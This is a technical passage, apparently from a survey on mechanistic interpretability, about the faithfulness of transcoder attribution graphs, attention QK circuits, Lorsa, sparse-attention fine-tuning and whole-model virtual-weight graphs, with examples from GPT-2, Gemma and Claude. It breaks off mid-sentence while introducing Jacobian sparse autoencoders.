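Mechanistic faithfulness concerns these intermediate steps. Ameisen and colleagues measure it by making the same change to an activation in both models and comparing the effects on later layers. *How Far Can Observation Take Us* uses the term observational faithfulness for a weaker property, which is that the replacement gives the same output as the original on every input in some set.

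### What a perfect match leaves open

Bushnaq and colleagues describe a replacement that exactly matches the original model's outputs on the training data but doesn't work by the same steps. For each training text, it uses a separate set of weights chosen to give the original model's output on that text. The replacement is therefore a giant lookup table, which anyone could build without looking inside the original model, and it gives no help with new text.

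Transcoders have less freedom than this, because they must reproduce the output of every MLP layer as well as the final prediction. Olah suggests that if two sorting algorithms had to hold the same contents in memory after every step, they would probably have to be the same algorithm. But Ameisen and colleagues warn that a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with zero reconstruction error on its training data might have learned a fundamentally different function. A CLT is also less constrained than Olah's sorting algorithms, because a feature at an early layer can write the result of a later step before the later layer has read anything.

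Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a test of behaviour can only distinguish mechanisms that behave differently in the test. Two mechanisms that always give the same outputs therefore count as equally faithful, even if the readable parts of one correspond to nothing in the other. Šekrst and Geld compare the replacement model to a model organism in biology, which researchers use to draw conclusions about another organism by assuming the two are similar. Their account of CLTs is too simple in treating matching outputs as the only criterion, since Ameisen and colleagues also train on every layer's output and test the effects of disturbances. These extra checks are enough only if a CLT can't pass them while using different steps from the original model.

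### A two-step circuit turned into a lookup table

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* answers this for a network small enough to know completely. The researchers set its weights by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is +1 or −1 and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The network has two MLP layers and no attention. The first layer has four neurons:

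e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a and b differ, one of e and f is 1 and the other is 0. If they are equal, both are 0. The same holds for g and h with c and d. The second layer has a single neuron:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

The sum e + f + g + h is 2 when both XORs are true, so i is 1. Otherwise the sum is at most 1 and i is 0. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream, so they don't interfere with each other.

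The researchers trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. It reconstructed the outputs of both layers perfectly, but only eight features fired, all in the first layer. Four of them each fire on one of the four inputs that make the whole expression true, and write the intermediate values and the final answer at the same time. The other four each detect that one of the XORs is false and cancel the corresponding intermediate values. In the CLT's graph, the inputs cause e, f, g and h and separately cause i, whereas in the network i depends entirely on e, f, g and h.

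Per-layer transcoders trained on the same network also reconstructed it perfectly, but they kept both steps. Their second-layer features read only e, f, g and h, and fired only when the expression was true.

We can see the difference by changing a value between the two steps. For a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1, the first layer gives e = 1 and g = 1, so i = 1. If we set e to 0 before the second layer runs, the original network computes ReLU(0 + 0 + 1 + 0 − 1) = 0, and its answer changes from true to false. The CLT has already written i = 1 from the first layer, so its answer stays true unless the edit switches on a second-layer feature that was never active in training.

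### Why the loss rewards skipping steps

A shallow network usually needs many more units than a deep one to compute the same function, so penalizing active features should push a CLT towards the original model's intermediate steps. But the training loss barely penalizes the number of layers each feature writes to. If a CLT enforces sparsity by keeping only the k strongest features, the loss doesn't penalize extra decoder vectors at all.

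Anthropic's penalty depends on the length of a feature's decoder vectors, joined end to end. If one feature writes to four layers with a vector of length 1 in each, the joined vector has length √4 = 2. If four separate features each write to one layer with a vector of length 1, their lengths add up to 4. In general, the penalty for writing to N layers grows like √N for one feature and like N for separate features.

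The tanh function in the penalty widens the gap further. Suppose every activation is 3 and the constant c is 1. A feature that writes to one layer adds tanh(3) = 0.995 to the penalty, and writing to three more layers raises this to tanh(6) = 0.99999. Using three additional features instead would raise the total to 3.98. So if an early feature is active anyway, letting it write the results of later steps increases the penalty far less than activating features that compute them.

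The researchers' preferred remedy is to measure the length of each of a feature's decoder vectors separately and add the lengths together, so that a feature that writes to four layers is penalized as much as four features. They had not tested this. It would make little difference in the example above, because tanh(12) is also practically 1. In an informal trial on a Qwen 3 model, using separate lengths hardly changed how active features were spread over the layers. Another option is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, say five. This would also reduce the computation needed for training, but a CLT could still skip steps within those five layers.

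### Signs of skipping in language models

Nobody knows the true circuits of GPT-2 small, so the evidence there is indirect. If CLTs skip steps, their early layers should have disproportionately many active features. The researchers trained a CLT on GPT-2 small with about 10,000 features per layer, of which 12 to 15 were active on average. The first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later ones. Per-layer transcoders trained the same way, with their losses summed, had similar numbers of active features at every layer, so the imbalance doesn't come from the model's activations alone.

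A second experiment used Gemma 2 2B and existing transcoders. On 60 prompts (memorised passages, hand-written prompts and ordinary sentences), the researchers added up the positive edges into the most likely next token and calculated what share of the total came from features in the first n layers. This share grew steadily with n for per-layer transcoders, whereas for the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) nearly all of the total came from the first two layers.

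Both results fit the theory, but a CLT that worked as intended, replacing chains of repeated features with one early feature, would also shift activity towards the start. The two sets of transcoders for Gemma came from different groups, so they may have differed in more than architecture. The pattern also isn't universal, since the middle layers in the Qwen CLT of Zhuo and colleagues had more than an average share of the active features.

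Telling a repeated feature from a skipped step requires breaking the connection between the layers in the original model. The behaviour should persist if the later layers only repeat what the first one wrote, and fail if they transform it into something new, as in the XOR network.

The researchers' most specific example is the MIT licence, a standard text that lets people "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell" software. After "and/or", Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" with a probability close to 1. In the graph from per-layer transcoders, two groups of late features produce this prediction. One promotes forms of the word "sell", including "sold" and "sale", and the other promotes present-tense verbs in lists. The model appears to use general grammar, with a few memorised corrections for this licence.

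The CLT's graph has features for "sell" and for the commas in this particular list, but these features connect mainly to features in the first two layers that either encode single tokens or fire on everything. The researchers found no counterpart to the present-tense group. A reader of this graph would conclude that the model simply looks up a memorised passage.

The researchers then tested the present-tense features on other text. The features fired on 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing them on the licence changed the model's prediction from "sell" to "selling". Suppressing them on an invented licence with a similar list pushed the model towards words such as "publishing" and "printing". This is good evidence that the suppressed direction affects verb forms in general, not only in a memorised text. It is weaker evidence about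 how the model normally reaches "sell", since pushing on a direction can change the output even if the model doesn't rely on it there. The researchers concede that the CLT might be right and that the intermediate structure might be an artefact of the per-layer transcoders.

### Whether it matters if the predictions are right

One critic of the XOR experiment objected that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs. He suggested feeding the network numbers other than +1 and −1, where a lookup table ought to fail. For a = 3, b = −1 and c = d = 1, the original network gives e = 3 and i = 2, although c and d are equal. The CLT's training did not determine what it should do with such an input. The researchers liked the idea but had not run the test.

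They distinguished faithfulness from good predictions on new inputs. Two models might multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by long multiplication. Their outputs would always match, but an explanation of how one works would be false of the other.

Which side is right depends on what the graph is for. If we could prove that the graph and the model agree closely on every input, we could use the graph to put an upper bound on the model's logit for a forbidden token, whatever steps the model used. Without such a proof, one of the few reasons to expect them to agree on untested inputs is that they use the same steps. The steps also matter for other purposes. A graph that turns calculations into lookups can't show whether the model calculated an answer or recalled it, and someone who plans to edit a step needs the model to have that step.

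### Disturbing both models

Ameisen and colleagues ran two kinds of test on Anthropic's 18-layer model. In the first, they took the graphs for 20 prompts, removed each feature in turn, and recorded how much each later feature changed in the original model. They compared these changes with the influence the graph assigned to each pair of features. The Spearman correlation was 0.72, on a scale where 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. The graph is therefore a fairly good guide to which effects are large. But the comparison used absolute values, so it doesn't test whether the graph gets the direction of each effect right.

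Some of this agreement comes from the way the researchers remove a CLT feature, which writes to many layers. They compute what the MLP outputs at every layer up to a chosen one would be without the feature, then hold the original model's MLP outputs at those values. The researchers point out that this makes the first link in a chain nearly certain to behave as the graph predicts. If feature A excites B, and B excites C, removing A lowers B almost automatically, so only the effect on C is a real test of the graph.

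Removing a feature in this way would not expose the shortcut in the XOR network either. Taking out the lookup feature for a true input removes e and g, which turns off i in the original network. It also turns off i in the CLT, because the CLT uses that same feature to write i. The outcome is the same for different reasons, and telling the two mechanisms apart requires a disturbance between the steps.

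Šekrst and Geld make a related point about an experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". When researchers replaced the transcoder's Texas features with California ones, the original model answered "Sacramento". Because the original model produces the answer, a misleading graph would tend to predict effects that don't appear. But the manipulated features still belong to the transcoder, so the test still depends on the substitute, though less.

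In a second, more demanding kind of test, *Circuit Tracing* perturbs the residual stream of the original model and of the local replacement model in the same way, at one token position, and compares the resulting changes layer by layer. The perturbations are random directions, the directions that CLT features read, and the effects of changing an earlier feature. The test holds attention weights fixed in both models.

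One layer later, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Most of that error comes from the difference in direction, since a cosine of 0.8 leaves an error of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 even with the best possible scaling. Over further layers, the directions gradually diverge, while the sizes can become wildly wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the sizes go wrong because the local model keeps its normalisation factors fixed, whereas the original model rescales the stream after a disturbance.

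Per-layer transcoders did about as well as CLTs. Their cosine similarities were close to those of CLTs and their error was lower after one layer, but in the largest per-layer transcoders errors then built up slightly faster. The ability to skip layers therefore did not make CLTs clearly less faithful overall on this measure.

These results look worse than the successful interventions in Anthropic's case studies, but the case studies used an easier test. The researchers usually changed a group of related features at once, checked whether the effects went in the expected direction, and used the layer where the effect was largest. They often had to push a feature well below zero to change the output. A graph can pass such tests and still be a poor basis for a numerical bound, which requires knowing the size of every effect.

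### Training on the output alone

Faithfulness can also suffer when researchers train a replacement directly on the model's predictions. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, did this with SAEs on GPT-2 small. An ordinary SAE spends some of its features on details of the activations that have little effect on the output. They therefore dropped the reconstruction term, fed the SAE's output into the remaining layers, and trained it on

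loss = KL(ŷ, y) + φ||f||₁

where y is the model's original distribution over next tokens, ŷ the distribution with the SAE in place, and f the feature activations. The weights of GPT-2 small stayed fixed.

They recognised that the SAE's output might take a different path through the later layers, for example through a transformation the model normally uses for something else. So they also trained a third version, adding a loss term that penalises the squared difference between the original and altered activations at every later layer. The table compares three SAEs on the residual stream before layer 6, chosen because they raise the model's loss by similar amounts.

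| Trained to match | Active features per token | Rise in the model's loss | Error in later layers | Features learned from another random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The activations at layer 6 | 69.4 | 0.145 | Low | Similar |
| The final output | 27.5 | 0.144 | Much higher | Quite different |
| The final output and all later layers | 36.8 | 0.125 | Almost as low as in the first row | Similar |

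Training on the output alone cut the number of active features by more than half, but the later activations moved far from their usual values. Many different sets of features seem able to produce the same predictions through different steps. The extra term ruled out most of these alternatives but required about nine more active features per token. Training either version took 2 to 3.5 times as long as training an ordinary SAE.

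Bushnaq and colleagues found the same problem in transcoders for their four-layer language model. They trained one set with each transcoder reading the original model's activations, and another with each reading activations that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders. A faithful copy of each MLP layer should work in both settings. With all the layers replaced, the first set raised the model's loss by as little as 0.18 on the original activations, but by about 2.9 to 3.5 on activations with errors. The second set raised it by as little as 0.32 on activations with errors, but by 1.6 to 2.2 on the original ones. The second set had learned to compensate for one another's mistakes as well as to imitate the MLP layers. CLTs behaved similarly.

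Their own method, which splits up the model's weights, stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 in every setting. During training, it removes the unimportant pieces in different combinations, because removing them all together would be too weak a test. Two pieces with opposite effects might cancel out, so removing both would change nothing even though removing either one alone would change the answer. The lookup table described earlier fails the stricter test because the entries for other texts interfere when they are switched back on.

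The decomposition only partly passes this test. In a search for the most damaging combination of removals, the KL divergence from the original model reached 0.83 after 20 steps and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is the right goal, since a search can exploit tiny effects that would never matter in practice, but they haven't settled how much robustness is enough.

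### Matching the derivatives

Even a transcoder for a single layer can learn the wrong mechanism. Olah shows this with a layer that computes the absolute value of each input as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A transcoder trained on random inputs learns this same solution. He then made 5% of the training inputs one repeated point, p, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere. The original layer does not treat p specially, but the transcoder learned a feature that fires on p and outputs p, so it handles that input with one active feature instead of three.

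Suppose the new feature computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and writes the result to all three positions. At p this gives (1, 1, 1), the same output as the original. If x₁ falls to 0.5, the original gives (0.5, 1, 1), but the new feature's activation falls to 0.5, so it writes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5).

The difference shows up in the Jacobian, the table of derivatives that says how much each output changes with each input. In the original layer, each output depends only on its own input. In the transcoder, near p, all three outputs depend on all three inputs. Olah therefore adds a penalty for the difference between the two Jacobians:

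||J_MLP − J_TC||²

Computing the full tables would take a lot of computation for a large layer. One can instead multiply both tables by a random vector v and penalise ||J_MLP v − J_TC v||², which takes little computation and is proportional to the full penalty on average. With this penalty the memorising feature disappeared, though the features for the first three inputs were still slightly off. (Jacobian SAEs are a different method, which trains for sparse derivatives between features.)

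Training can exploit the objective by giving a transcoder feature large weights and a very negative bias, so that it barely fires but has a steep slope. A tanh sparsity penalty discourages this. Matching the Jacobian perfectly can also be undesirable. If the model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, the Jacobian contains small traces of those other features, and a perfect match would copy this interference. Olah presents all of this as preliminary and tested it only on the toy problem.

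The same idea might help with skipped steps. In the XOR network, when both XORs are true, the derivative of i with respect to e is 1 in the original second layer. In the CLT it is 0, because no second-layer feature reads e. A penalty on that difference would push the CLT to restore the second step.

The derivatives of transcoders that researchers already use are a poor match for those of the original layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the Jacobians of Gemma 3 4B's MLP layers with those of its public transcoders. In the late layers, keeping only the most active neurons, with no further training, matched the original derivatives at least as well as the full transcoder did. They also trained transcoders to stay aligned with the neurons. Each resulting feature combined a few neurons, and reconstruction was only slightly worse, so at least some of the mismatch seems to come from the training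 objective and not from a need for sparse features.

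## Attention in the graph

Transcoders replace only the MLP layers. In GPT-2 small, all information that moves between token positions passes through the 144 attention heads, and most feature graphs treat those heads' attention patterns as given.

### What a head moves and where it looks

If x_i is the residual stream vector at position i, a head computes

s_ij = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j

A_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik)

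output_i = Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j

where j and k run over position i and all earlier positions. The first line gives each earlier position a score. Position i supplies the query, which is roughly what the head is looking for, and position j supplies the key, which is what it might find there. W_QK is a fixed matrix that combines the head's query and key weights. The second line, a softmax, turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. These two lines make up the QK circuit, which determines where the head looks. The third line is the OV circuit. It determines what the head carries from the positions it looks at, using another fixed matrix, W_OV.

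The softmax makes each position's attention weight depend on the scores of all the positions. With three positions scoring 2, 0 and 0, the first gets a weight of 0.79. If the second position's score rises to 2, the weight on the first falls to 0.47, although its own score hasn't changed.

Transcoder graphs keep the OV circuit but freeze the attention weights, so they leave out the QK circuit. An edge can show that a feature at one position increased another feature's activation five tokens later through a head with an attention weight of 0.8, but not why the weight was 0.8.

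A bound that covers every prompt can't use attention weights recorded on one prompt. Since attention weights are never negative and add up to 1, a head can't raise a logit by more than it would if all its attention went to the position that raises that logit most. We could therefore bound the head's effect without explaining its QK circuit, but only by assuming this worst case. Making that assumption for all 144 heads would probably give a very loose bound.

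### Aunt Sally and the multiple-choice question

*Circuit Tracing* gives two examples in which the decisive step happens in the frozen attention patterns. In the first, Claude 3.5 Haiku reads "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" and continues with "Sally". The attribution graph has strong edges from features on the earlier "Sally" to features that promote the word "Sally" and to the output itself. These edges correctly show that the model wrote "Sally" because the name appeared earlier, but they don't show why it copied that word instead of "visiting" or "sad".

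Earlier work on two-layer models had explained this behaviour. One head marks each token with the token before it, so "Sally" carries the information that it follows "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", another head, called an induction head, attends to "Sally" because it follows "Aunt", and copies it. Ameisen and colleagues concede that their graphs could be seen as a step backwards on this example.

The second example is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model answers B. The graph traces this answer to the letter "B" and to a feature active on the tokens after it, but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. A model that always picked the second option could produce the same graph. The researchers inspected the prompt by hand and found three features that fire on correct answers to multiple-choice questions.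 Interventions showed that these features matter, but the graph had not connected them to the choice.

### Splitting a score into pairs of features

A head's score depends on two positions, so its explanation needs features from both. Suppose feature p has activation f_p and direction d_p at the query position, and feature q has activation g_q and direction d_q at the key position. Multiplying out the first equation gives

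s_ij = Σ_p Σ_q f_p g_q (d_pᵀ W_QK d_q) + terms for biases, position vectors and errors

The part in brackets is a fixed number for each head and pair of features. If it is 0.5 and the two activations are 3 and 2, the pair adds 3 to the score. Removing either feature removes the whole 3, so measuring the two features separately and adding the results would count the contribution twice. An ordinary edge can't represent this contribution because it has a single source, and the contribution depends on both features.

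The number of feature pairs grows with the square of the number of features. A head's score for one pair of positions has 6,400 feature terms if 80 features are active at each position, and 25,600 if 160 are active. A 20-token prompt has 210 pairs of positions, so with 80 active features the 144 heads of GPT-2 small would have about 194 million terms. Covering every possible prompt would require listing about 604 million fixed coefficients per head for a single dictionary of 24,576 features.

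Most of these numbers may be small. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) uses a crosscoder, a dictionary whose features each describe the activations of many layers at once. It reports that the interaction coefficients are quite sparse after adjusting for how active each feature typically is, and in its example one pair interacts far more strongly than any other. A bound would still require a limit on the combined effect of the many weak pairs.

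The terms don't have to be pairs of dictionary features. Bushnaq and colleagues divide the model's weights into pieces and split each score into terms for pairs of those pieces. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) looks for a few low-dimensional subspaces in which queries and keys produce a high score when they line up.

### Induction and names in GPT-2 small

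Ge and colleagues use pairs of features to complete their linear graphs of GPT-2 small. They first trace an output back through the OV circuits and transcoders, with attention fixed. Then they pick the attention weights that matter most, split the scores behind those weights into contributions from pairs of features, and trace those features back in the same way.

On text in which "WebM" appears twice, this recovers the whole induction mechanism. The feature that predicts the second "M" gets most of its input through a head in layer 5. That head attends from the second "Web" to the first "M" mainly because a "Web" feature at the query position interacts with a feature at the key position that means "the previous token was Web". The key-position feature comes mainly from a head in layer 2 that attends to the previous token, and this head relies on features that encode position. A graph with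 frozen attention would contain only the copying of the "M".

The same method explains how the same heads can work differently in two versions of the "Mary and John" task. When the sentence begins "John and Mary", a feature marks "Mary" as a name that follows "and". The second "John" activates an induction feature that promotes "and", because "and" followed the first "John". This helps the final token attend to the name after "and", and a name mover head then copies "Mary". When the sentence begins "Mary and John", the name after "and" is the wrong one. "Mary" instead activates a feature for the likely main topic of a text, and the final token attends to "Mary" through that feature.

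Ge and colleagues call this interpretation non-rigorous, and it is based on only one pair of prompts. If it is correct, a list of important heads would not show the difference between the two searches.

### Tracing attention without replacing it

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) added pairs of features to Anthropic's attribution graphs. The researchers had to explain why a head attends where it does and also find which heads carry each edge. The second task is difficult between distant layers because an edge can pass through a chain of heads. In a model with 12 heads per layer, information that crosses five attention layers can take one of 12 heads or bypass them all at each layer, so there are 13⁵, or 371,293, possible routes.

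Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing SAEs on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between adjacent layers. Each edge then passes through at most one head at a time, so they can calculate each head's share. But the original MLP layers keep running along with the attention layers, so the edges through the MLPs are gradients again and may hold only for one prompt. They had also tried features that replace or reconstruct the output of attention layers, but errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graphs.

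With this method, the "Sally" edge passes through a small set of heads. Their attention scores come partly from a general search for names and partly from a search for names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the keys of 3–10% of the model's heads, the model stopped copying "Sally" and predicted typical names for aunts. They needed fewer than half as many heads when they froze the attention patterns of the rest, probably because those heads otherwise compensate.

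In the multiple-choice question, the heads that carry the answer respond to the "correct answer" features on option B (1945). These heads generally attend to correct answers, and do so more strongly when the context calls for a choice between options. Suppressing the "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to another option changed the model's answer. But where these features come from is still partly unknown, because error nodes obscure the features' inputs from other tokens.

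A third example shows that the identity of the head can matter as much as the features it carries. The model answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, the features that lead to the answer get strong input from similar features on "banana", but the input comes through different heads, which explains the different answers. One group of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits and adds a signal that the statement is plausible, while another attends to it when the colour doesn't fit and adds a signal that something is wrong. Replacing yellow features with red ones in the queries of these heads was enough to change the answer from yes to no.

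The method splits up the attention scores but not the weights computed from them. Explaining why a head attended to one position may require explaining why the others scored lower, and for now the researchers have to look for such effects by hand.

### Replacing the attention layers

Low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, does for attention layers what transcoders do for MLP layers. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, trained it to predict an attention layer's output from the layer's input. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 Lorsa heads replace the 12 heads of each layer, and only the 64 most active write to the stream at any token. A Lorsa head computes

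z_i = Σ_j A_ij (w_v · x_j)

and adds z_i w_o to the stream. It therefore reads a single direction, w_v, and writes a single direction, w_o, whereas an original head in this model reads and writes 64.

Lorsa's many small heads are meant to separate computations that the model spreads over several heads or combines in one head. About half of the Lorsa heads in Pythia-160M correspond mainly to one original head, a quarter to two, and the rest to three or more. In a Lorsa for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, three heads respond to the first number in "36+62=". One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers that end in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers that end in 6, 7 or 8, so together they identify the number as 36.

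The QK half is much less simple. Performance fell sharply when the researchers gave queries and keys fewer dimensions than in the original heads, so they kept all 64 dimensions and let groups of 64 Lorsa heads share the same QK weights. Explaining where a Lorsa head attends therefore still requires pairs of features. Lorsa also learns its own attention patterns, so an explanation of where a Lorsa head attends may not apply to the original heads. In one comparison, Lorsa left 11.3% of the variance in the attention output unexplained, compared with 12.4% when the researchers forced it to keep the original QK weights.

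Lorsa's errors are generally higher than those of SAEs on the same layers, partly because an SAE takes as input the activations it has to reconstruct, while Lorsa has to compute them.

He et al. also combined Lorsa with transcoders to replace both the attention and MLP layers of a two-layer transformer. The resulting graph contained a clear induction circuit, including the features behind the attention scores. They found no other interesting behaviour, which they attribute to the small model's limited abilities. They don't report how often the replacement model's predictions agree with the original's.

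OpenMOSS, the group at Fudan University behind Lorsa, has since built what it calls complete replacement models for Qwen3-1.7B. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, announced a public tool that draws graphs from them. The graphs show Lorsa heads as nodes next to transcoder features and list, for each head, the pairs of query and key features that contribute most to its attention. They cover both halves of attention in a model more than ten times the size of GPT-2 small. But neither this announcement nor the tool's release page, Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, gives figures for how well the replacement models match the original's output. The errors that built up in Anthropic's attempts are a reason to expect a worse match when attention is replaced as well as the MLP layers.

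### Training the model to attend less

Another approach is to change the model so that there is less attention to explain. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, fine-tuned GPT-2 with a gate on every link between two positions in every head. A closed gate sets the link's attention weight to exactly zero, which an ordinary softmax never does. Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's prediction loss at or below a chosen target.

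For GPT-2, the target loss was 3.50, compared with 3.48 for the original model, which means about 2% higher perplexity. At that loss, only 0.22% of the attention links stayed open, so most heads move no information at most positions. The 7-billion-parameter model OLMo kept 0.44% of its links at a target loss of 2.29, compared with 2.25 for the original.

Draye and colleagues then trained cross-layer transcoders on the original and the sparse GPT-2 and compared ten attribution graphs. To account for 90% of the attribution behind an edge, the sparse model needed on average 16.1 times fewer key-query pairs (links between two positions within a head) and 3.4 times fewer heads. Calculating these shares took minutes per graph instead of hours because closed gates contribute nothing.

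On the prompt 'The opposite of "large" is', five heads carry 80% of the effect of the "large" features on the prediction "small", compared with more than 40 in the original model. The keys of these five heads depend on features for "opposite" and "large", so the graph shows why the heads attend to "large" as well as what they copy from it.

But fine-tuning changes the weights, so these graphs describe a new model, which may not work by the same steps as GPT-2 despite the nearly equal loss. Developers could avoid this problem by deploying the sparse model itself, since the graphs would then explain the attention in use. Before deploying the sparse version of GPT-2, they would have to test it on longer texts, because the fine-tuning used sequences of only 64 tokens and the original accepts up to 1,024. The gates also depend on the input, so a link that is closed on every test prompt may still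 open on another.

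## One graph for all inputs

Features, like attention links, may be inactive on every test prompt but active on some other prompt. An attribution graph contains only the features active on its own prompt, so even a large collection of graphs could miss a feature that raises the logit of a forbidden token.

Merging many graphs into one may not solve this. A mathematician commenting on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which defends trying to understand networks completely, asked whether every small region of the data might have its own explanation, with no single explanation covering them all. Separately, Bushnaq and colleagues point out that nobody can calculate the model's output from their own attribution graphs without running the model, because an edge records how much one node influenced another but not the function that connects them.

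A whole-model graph would have to contain every feature in the dictionary, along with its threshold and all its incoming weights, including those from features that suppress it. It would also need rules for calculating attention weights and normalisation factors, which single-prompt graphs copy from the original model. To support a guarantee, it would need a limit on the reconstruction errors that holds for every input. Goodfire's cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for GPT-2 small, with 49,152 features per layer, allows about 159 billion direct links between features at the same token position, not counting links through attention heads. People could read such a graph only if they could safely ignore nearly all of the links.

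### Features that matter because they are off

Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features, and Anthropic's researchers found that features for familiar people and things suppress them. To explain why the model makes up an answer in a particular case, we need to know what kept the "can't answer" features off. But an attribution graph shows only active features by default, so it leaves out the suppressed ones.

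Researchers can add an inactive feature to a graph if they already suspect it matters. Anthropic's team found the "can't answer" features by comparing prompts about a known person, such as Michael Jordan, with prompts about an invented one, "Michael Batkin", and examining the features active on at least one. *Circuit Tracing* also suggests searching for features that a single ablation would switch on, which would not require suspecting them in advance.

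Leaving inactive features out of a graph is a serious problem for a safety guarantee. Suppose a feature that promotes a forbidden token receives +5 from feature A and −6 from feature B. When A and B are both active, the total is −1, so the feature stays off and doesn't appear in the graph. A prompt that activates A without B gives it an input of +5, which can turn it on. If B happens to be active on every prompt an auditor tries, the feature won't appear in any of the auditor's graphs.

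### Virtual weights and interference

The obvious way to build a whole-model graph is to use the replacement model's virtual weights, which don't depend on the prompt. In a CLT, the virtual weight V_st from a feature s to a later feature t is the dot product of t's encoder vector with the sum of the decoder vectors that s writes to the residual stream before t reads from it. These weights cover features that are inactive on a given prompt and can be negative, so the graph would include the links that suppress the "can't answer" features.

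A single graph for all inputs would also include many meaningless links. The features share one residual stream, which has fewer dimensions than there are features, so their directions can't all be perpendicular. In GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.036 in absolute value. Among 49,152 random directions, about 275 would by chance have an absolute cosine above 0.1 with any given feature's encoder vector. Most of those 275 may never be active at the same time as that feature, in which case the weights between them have no effect. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. When they listed the largest virtual weights of a feature that promotes names of games, many of the connected features were hard to interpret or had no clear relation to games.

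Their main remedy is to adjust each weight by how often the two features are active together:

TWERA_st = V_st · E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t]

Here a_s and a_t are the source and target activations, and E is an average over a large sample of text. The name stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution. Suppose one source has a virtual weight of 2 but is never active with the target. Another has a virtual weight of only 0.1, but its average activation is 8 when the target is active, with more weight given to tokens where the target is strong. The adjusted weights are 2 × 0 = 0 for the first source and 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 for the second. For the game feature, this adjustment removed many unrelated connections and kept the sensible ones, including a link to a feature for ultimate frisbee.

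One drawback of the adjustment is that many links with tiny virtual weights end up among the strongest, so the ranking depends heavily on which features occur together. *Circuit Insights* (2025) objects that the result therefore depends on the chosen dataset and no longer reliably describes the weights alone. The adjustment handles suppression especially badly, because if one feature always prevents another from firing, the two are never active together and their adjusted weight is zero.

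We can't leave interference out of a guarantee just because two features never occur together in a sample of ordinary text. A strange prompt might activate both, and then the large weight between them would matter. We could leave out the link only after proving that no input activates both features.

### Where the weights were readable

The clearest success was two-digit addition. Ameisen and colleagues considered all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with numbers from 0 to 99, and kept only the features active on at least ten prompts. For Anthropic's 18-layer model, they published the virtual weights between 2,931 such features. Most of the edges make sense. Features that detect one of the two numbers feed "lookup table" features, such as one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. These feed features for the sum, such as one for sums ending in 5, which also receives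 input from the feature for 7 plus 8.

A short calculation explains why the lookup features are needed. With attention fixed, a feature that reads the two numbers directly receives one contribution from each, so its inputs h satisfy

h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4)

If the feature fires on both 1+4 and 2+3, both terms on the left are above its threshold. Then at least one term on the right must be above the threshold too, so the feature also fires on a sum of 4 or 6. Therefore, no feature can detect "the sum is 5" in one step.

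Restricting the domain to addition removes most of the interference, because features with no role in it drop out. Researchers can also plot each feature's activity on every possible input, which let Ameisen and colleagues correct their labels. They had mislabeled a feature for 6 plus 9 as one for sums ending in 5, based on ordinary text. But a guarantee for a domain this small hardly requires a graph, since anyone can run the model on all 10,000 prompts.

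Outside addition, they had some success with refusals in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where general features for harmful requests receive input from features for specific kinds of harm. But they mostly found the whole-model weights hard to understand. They attribute this to interference and to attention, because a virtual weight covers only the direct path at one token position. Including the paths through attention would require a weight for every head and every chain of heads, as well as an explanation of where each head attends.

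Overly specific features also make general rules harder to find. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features became less general as the CLT grew, so a larger dictionary may reduce the reconstruction error but split one rule into many. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) is more optimistic about vision transformers and proposes reading concept circuits for all inputs directly from a CLT's weights.

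### Training for few edges

Researchers can also train features to have fewer links, instead of filtering the links afterwards. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, by Lucy Farnik and colleagues, compares a feature to a function in a computer program. A function with five arguments is fairly easy to understand, but one that uses all 32,000 of its arguments is almost impossible to understand, even if every argument has a clear name.

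They train two SAEs together, one on an MLP layer's input x and one on its output y, with the loss

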